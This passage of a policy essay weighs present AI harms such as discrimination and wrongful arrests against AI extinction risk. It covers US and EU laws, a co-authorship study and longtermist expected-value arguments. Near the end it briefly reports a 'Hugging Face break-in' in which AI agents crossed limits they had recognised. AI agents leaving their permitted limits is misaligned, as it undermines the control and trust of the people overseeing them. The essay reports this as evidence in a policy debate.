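New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day as Colorado's replacement law. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious incidents. The two laws came from different legislatures, and there is no sign that Colorado's legislators narrowed their law on discrimination because New York's were worried about catastrophe.

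Other states have kept making rules about present harms. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, lists an Illinois law on AI in employment as in force since 1 January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act so that employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, or use postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. Mills reports that, since October, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. Mills also reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. That bill began as a plan to let private bodies certify AI systems, and outside checks of this kind could cover discrimination as well as loss of control.

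Illinois is evidence against the view that American legislators have lost interest in bias. Its law covers only employment, so it is narrower than Colorado's first one, but it applies now. A fair assessment would need to include every state and consider how well each enforces its rules.

### Who writes papers with whom

Research could shift away from present harms without any legislature acting. Roytburg and Miller made the largest count of papers from the two communities, but they set out to measure how far apart the communities are, not whether research has shifted from one to the other.

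The researchers collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check from the title and abstract that each paper was actually about AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

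The totals are almost even, whereas one would expect a lopsided result if superintelligence had taken over the field. They cover six years, however, so ethics could have led at the beginning and fallen behind by the end. Roytburg and Miller also plot the growth of both fields by year, but their collection lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, so a fall in the last year would be weak evidence of a real decline.

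The safety papers cover more than superintelligence. The list of safety terms includes "testing", "explainability" and "human feedback" as well as "self-preservation" and "existential risk". A paper on why a medical model fails when a hospital buys a new scanner could count as safety research, even though it would help protect patients today.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

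The overall figure can be consistent with the two separate figures even though it is higher than both. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, the separate figures would give about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 across the divide, so 177 out of 213 collaborations, or 83 per cent, would be within one camp. This assumes that everybody belongs to one camp or the other. Roytburg and Miller class 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, so the overall figure seems either to leave out more than half of the researchers or to assign them to a side. Either way, it probably exaggerates the split.

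Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the safety and ethics camps, which suggests that contact depends on a few people. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people working with a great many others rather than from the divide between the camps.

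They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9 per cent were connected, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to one another.

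Even a perfect map of co-authors couldn't show whether one field of research is displacing another. Two groups that never write together can both grow, and people can use each other's work without collaborating. If a university has money for one new lecturer and chooses a specialist in deceptive models over a specialist in fair lending, fairness research loses a post. The map wouldn't show that loss, because it includes only papers that were written.

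Grants and salaries would be a better measure, but comparable figures are hard to produce. AI companies do much of the safety research and seldom publish what they spend on it, while much ethics research is funded through ordinary university posts that aren't labelled as AI ethics. Work on opaque models or unreliable tests would also be hard to classify, because safety and ethics researchers both study them.

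### Industry pressure and competition

The table applies the three conditions to each case.

| Case | Work on present harms fell or stalled? | Does the timing fit? | Does a record give fear of superintelligence as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Not shown, beyond the agenda itself | Yes | Partly: concern about extreme risks shaped the agenda |
| British institute's remit, 2025 | Yes for bias, no for fraud and child sexual abuse | Partly | No: the government cited security and growth |
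| EU duties on high-risk systems | Yes, by 12 to 16 months | Partly | No: legislators cited late standards and late authorities |
| EU rules on sexual deepfakes | No, a new ban began | – | – |
| Colorado's discrimination law | Yes | Poorly | No: opponents cited free speech, equal protection and cost |
| Research papers, 2020–2025 | Not shown | Not shown | No |

No case meets all three conditions. The British institute comes closest, because its government ranked some risks above bias in so many words.

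In each place where protection against discrimination weakened, protection against AI-enabled sexual abuse survived or grew. The British institute dropped bias from its work but kept child sexual abuse. The EU postponed its rules for hiring tools in the same law that banned "undressing" apps. In the United States, the administration that attacked Colorado's law had already supported the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

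Distraction does not easily explain this difference. If fear of superintelligence made officials impatient with ordinary harms, we would expect them to have neglected deepfakes as well as bias. Industry pressure is a better explanation. A ban on undressing apps costs most companies very little, and hardly anyone will defend such apps in public. Discrimination audits cost money at every bank, employer and insurer that uses automated decisions, and they may reveal problems that a company then has to pay for. Politics matters as well, since American conservatives object to the idea that a company should correct unequal outcomes between groups, while members of both parties want to protect girls from fake nudes.

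Competition between countries gave governments another reason to cut back regulation. Trump argues that state laws on algorithmic discrimination threaten America's lead in AI, and European politicians worry about falling further behind. The critics could broaden their claim to cover the ambition to build superintelligence as well as the fear of extinction. If a government dropped bias audits because it hoped to build superintelligence before its rivals, talk of superintelligence would have harmed people like Mobley. This would fit O'Sullivan's account of how companies make the technology seem inevitable. But the documents from Brussels and Colorado concern the cost and competitiveness of AI in general, and a government that didn't expect superintelligence could have written them too.

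The same pressures have weakened laws about catastrophe. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after getting its maximum fines cut from $30 million to $3 million. Trump's task force is meant to challenge state AI laws regardless of which danger they address. If legislators had been preoccupied with extinction, laws about catastrophe should have passed easily while laws on discrimination failed. More often, supporters of both kinds of law have faced the same opponents. In May 2026, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's governor all opposed a state senator who wanted to keep the duty to prevent discrimination, and none of them had asked her to focus on superintelligence instead.

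## How to weigh certain harm against uncertain catastrophe

A government that wants protection from both biased software and uncontrollable machines has to decide how much to spend on each. The harm to Robert Williams, who spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail, is certain. Human extinction would be a far greater harm, but no AI system has come close to causing it and perhaps none ever will. People who compare such different harms often use expected value, multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. Longtermists have taken this method furthest.

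### The longtermist case

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts from a scenario he considers conservative, in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives in expectation.

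Bostrom also considers a future in which people settle space and live as software, which could contain 10^52 lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he writes, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. A reader quoted this passage in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and was right to be puzzled, because Bostrom's inputs give 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he states. His conclusion stays the same because either figure is far larger than all present harms put together. Most arguments would fail with an error that large, and the fact that this one doesn't is a reason to be wary of the method.

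In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they define as everything from about a century ahead. They apply this thesis to societies deciding how to spend money and to individuals choosing a charity or a career. They argue that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefits come then.

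The effects of most actions fade, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that the world can enter a "persistent state", one it would stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, because a machine can copy itself indefinitely. If people today can change the chance of entering such a state, the effects of their actions won't fade.

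"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, compares work on AI with insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000. The paper assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and estimates that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. On its most cautious estimate of the future, 10^14 lives, every $100 saves the equivalent of 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as bednets would. On its main estimate of 10^24 lives, $100 saves the equivalent of a trillion, which is more than the number of people now alive, so on these figures no spending on present harms, however certain, could do as much good.

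### A case that counts only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments can't use the argument that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters don't accept that claim. A government that followed the argument would also raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for sealed underground colonies for minuscule reductions in risk, and it would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

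Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign instead for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already use for road safety. Their own calculation runs as follows:

1. The US government spends $400 billion over ten years to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.
2. This lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points.
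3. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that, or 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. The lowest value the Department of Transportation places on preventing one death is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year. That leaves $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

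They estimate that about 80 per cent of this benefit goes to Americans who were alive in 2025, so someone who thinks the 10^24 future lives are nonsense can still accept the conclusion.

The second step is the weak one because it rests on a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say it is plausible that these measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, cutting the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They believe the true effect is nearer 0.5 points. On their cautious figures, the programme's costs would exceed its benefits if the effect were below about 0.06 points.

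Roughly $300 billion of the programme's cost is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley can justify that part from the damage Covid-19 did. AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion, but Shulman and Thornley call their estimates of AI risk their most speculative. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to be worth its cost. A reduction of that size may well be achievable, but nobody has shown that it is.

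### What a billion dollars buys

About 8 billion people are alive today. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.001 per cent chance amounts to 80,000. These totals are a poor guide to spending because they leave out how much anyone can lower the risk. If nothing could lower it, even 80 million expected deaths would be no reason to spend money on prevention.

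What matters is how much difference the next billion dollars would make. Suppose it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. Other assumptions give very different prices:

| Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 | $4,000 |
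| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125 million |

At $125,000 a life, the spending is a bargain by the standards of the Department of Transportation, whose main figure for preventing one death is $11.8 million, but a charity could save a life for about a thirtieth of the price by distributing bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, comes to $12,500 a life if only people alive today count. That is still more than bednets cost, so their claim that AI work does more good depends on counting future people. Shulman and Thornley don't need to count future people because they use a lower standard, which is what the American government already pays to save American lives.

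The size of the population is known, and there is fairly good evidence for the cost of saving a life with bednets. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, whether it would kill everyone, or how far spending would reduce the risk. The probability of catastrophe matters less than people tend to think, because it mainly limits how many lives a remedy could save. If the risk is 0.001 per cent, eliminating it would save at most 80,000 expected lives. A remedy that doesn't reduce the risk would save none, even if the risk were 10 per cent.

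Spending on prevention could even increase the danger. For example, people could use asteroid-deflection technology for mining or war and send an asteroid towards the Earth. Safety research might likewise make a company confident enough to release a stronger model sooner. If spending did increase the danger, the table would need a row with a negative number of lives saved.

### Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

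In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that, for longtermists, prevention often matters less when the danger is greater. He accepts their moral assumptions for the sake of argument and questions only their arithmetic.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the whole future is then

V = v × (1 − r) / r

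The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged.

1. The chance that this effort prevents extinction is f × r.
2. If it does, humanity gains the present century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + V = v / r.
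3. The effort is therefore worth (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v.

The risk, r, cancels out. When r is high, the effort is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is likely to be short. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. If the effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point gains half a century's worth of value when the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century's worth when it is 20 per cent.

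Longtermists can escape this result if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the remaining days. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century.

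Thorstad considers three reasons to expect lasting safety: people may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and humanity may settle other planets. He finds all three inconclusive, and doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the dangerous period, for example by managing the other risks. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critical post, says this omission puts "a big asterisk on his argument". The criticism is serious, because many people who want to build superintelligence hope it will end that period.

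Uncertainty about the future also favours the longtermists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will survive for a billion years, or that they won't. Suppose someone gives only a 10 per cent chance to a future with two dangerous centuries followed by an extinction risk of 0.01 per cent per century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries in that future, so a 10 per cent chance of it makes the effort worth about 16.

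Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives more directly. Bostrom assumes that if humanity avoids extinction once, it will last the full billion years, but it would face the risk again every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Longtermists often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would therefore be an enormous achievement, and mostly one that only later generations could bring about.

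Thorstad's simple model raises the billion-dollar programme's cost per life saved. With 10^14 future lives, lowering the risk by one in a million saves 100 million lives at $10 each. If each century instead contains ten billion lives and carries a 20 per cent risk, the same reduction is worth 50,000 lives at $20,000 each, and bednets save lives for less. If the money lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for AI, the cost falls to $2,000 per life and AI work again costs less than bednets. Present needs can therefore compete with AI risk, but the result depends on how much the money lowers the risk, which nobody knows.

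None of this refutes Shulman and Thornley. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and his models don't count against those efforts.

### What known victims are owed

By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had spent €6.9 billion on redress for the childcare benefits scandal, or nearly €158,000 for each recognised victim. The same money would save well over a million lives if malaria charities could use all of it efficiently. But a minister who gave the parents' compensation to those charities would wrong the parents, however many lives that saved, because the state never promised the money to anyone else and owes these families redress for ruining them.

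Expected value calculations treat all losses alike, whoever caused them, so they have no natural place for a debt to people one has harmed. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* mentions duties of repair, citing the philosopher Chiara Cordelli, as one possible reason to put present obligations before the welfare of the far future. If the Dutch government can't spend the compensation on bednets instead, it can't spend it on alignment research either.

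The claim to repair is strong but narrow. It applies only to whoever did the harm, so the Dutch state owes the parents money and a foundation in California doesn't. It also covers only people who have already suffered. A regulator trying to prevent discrimination next year is helping applicants whom nobody can yet name, and their claim on public money doesn't rest on past harm.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough is at stake, people ought to choose something close to the best option, even if it means giving up things they could normally keep. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some duties might hold whatever the stakes. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle behind their argument, that high stakes make duties and personal freedoms insignificant by comparison. The disagreement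 matters less for the Dutch parents than it may seem, because a rich state can pay what it owes them and also fund safety research.

Another argument for favoring known victims depends on whether many small claims add up to a large one. If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, each person alive avoids about as much danger as a 500-mile drive carries. Williams could fairly say that 30 hours in jail was worse for him than that drive would be for anyone. Karri Heikkinen argues in a 2021 essay that whether small claims add up is important in deciding if improving the far future should be a global priority.

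Greaves and MacAskill reply that people who refuse to add up small claims would have to reject some obvious duties. A Briton who decided to fight in the Second World War improved any other person's prospects only slightly, but may still have been obliged to fight. They concede in a footnote that nobody in their examples gives up a chance to save many identified people. Their reply is still a good one for extinction. Each person's chance of benefiting is small, but each would lose far more in the catastrophe than Williams did.

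### Remedies that nobody can check

It is easier to measure whether a policy reduces AI's current harms than whether safety work prevents extinction. Counting the next year's wrongful arrests helps show whether Detroit's ban on arrests based on a face match alone is working. But if humanity survives, that could be because a safety team prevented extinction or because the danger never existed. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence about what AI safety work achieves.

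Most people dislike unknown odds. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the bet. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that the chance of extinction is already unknown, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has no clear reason to oppose spending money to lower it.

That may persuade a donor, but it doesn't help a legislator much. If people can check a remedy's results, they can replace it when it fails, whereas a programme that nobody can check may waste money for decades. This difference between the two kinds of remedy has narrowed, though. Testers can now measure how often an agent leaves its permitted limits before and after a change to its instructions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but they still can't measure how much such a change lowers the chance of extinction.

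AlgorithmWatch complains that estimates of catastrophe are personal judgments, and this is true of every such figure. Greaves and MacAskill work out which guesses would make their own argument fail. If the future holds 10^14 lives, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing it saves a thousandth of a life, less than the same sum spent on bednets. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. Shulman and Thornley answer that their estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. That is true of the size of the risk, but their conclusion also depends on how much their measures would reduce it.

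A minister who spends nothing on AI risk because the figures are invented has still made a choice, and it is a good one only if the risk is very small or the money would achieve very little. The minister should be most suspicious of a policy that is worthwhile on one invented figure but not on another that is just as plausible.

### Absurd choices

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory that always requires such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

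Some people defend letting a tiny chance of an immense benefit outweigh a certain smaller one, partly because rejecting that view also seems strange. Suppose a series of gambles starts with a certain benefit, and each gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but has a far bigger prize. The last offers an almost hopeless chance of something immense. Anyone who prefers the first to the last must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a better prize, however much better it is.

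Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the chances aren't too small for governments to act on. People wear seat belts to guard against one-in-a-million risks, and Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could lower AI risk by ten times as much, or one in 100,000. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, and they concede that chances this small may be a problem for individuals. The objection to acting on tiny chances is therefore strong against telling someone to stop buying bednets and fund AI research instead, but fairly weak against a national research budget.

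### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) discusses the editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks they overlooked a rule of risk management, which his title sums up: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price argues that people who want to dismiss a threat to humanity need much stronger evidence than those who want to investigate it, even if they are experts, because dismissing a real threat would be far worse than investigating a false one. Hospital staff similarly investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse than running an unnecessary test. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent is worse.

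Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit, that people should accept no more risk to humanity from AI than the risk of a serious accident on an airline flight, which is roughly one in ten million. The space shuttle was much more dangerous. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

But he doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. It could be a year, a new model or the whole development of general AI. The acceptable chance of disaster also can't fall in strict proportion to the number of people at risk. If a serious accident kills all 200 people on board, the airline rate means 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. With 8 billion lives at stake, the chance of extinction would have to be one in 400 trillion to match that, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe.

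Many speculative dangers would meet even the higher threshold of one in ten million. Somebody might claim that a particle accelerator, a radio message to aliens or a gene-edited mosquito could end the world, and it would be hard to prove that the chance was lower than that. The extreme case is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger can justify any demand by claiming that enough is at stake.

Price's first answer is that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This gives them a reason to dismiss the stranger, but it doesn't settle disputes among experts, and he accepts that there are major figures on both sides of this one. His second answer is that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people were probably already worried. Greaves and MacAskill cite a better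 source, a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent. But Shulman and Thornley warn that the researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly. The survey is therefore poor evidence for 5 per cent in particular, but the true probability would have to be 500,000 times lower to fall below Price's threshold.

The objection loses much of its force once we consider what "taking a risk seriously" involves. Reading an engineer's memo takes an afternoon, so a low bar makes sense. Stopping a technology should have to meet a higher bar because it can lead to deaths. Shulman and Thornley note, for example, that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures. Price therefore has a good answer to editors who wanted the discussion to stop. He has no comparable argument that preventing extinction should get more money than preventing wrongful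 arrests, because that depends on what the money would change.

A parliamentary committee could give an hour to each person who fears the accelerator, the aliens or the mosquito, and continue only with those who had evidence. People who fear superintelligence would have struggled to provide it in 2023, when they had mostly thought experiments and small laboratory examples. Since the Hugging Face break-in, they can present the agents' own records, which show that machines crossed limits they had recognised, but not that machines are able to destroy anyone.
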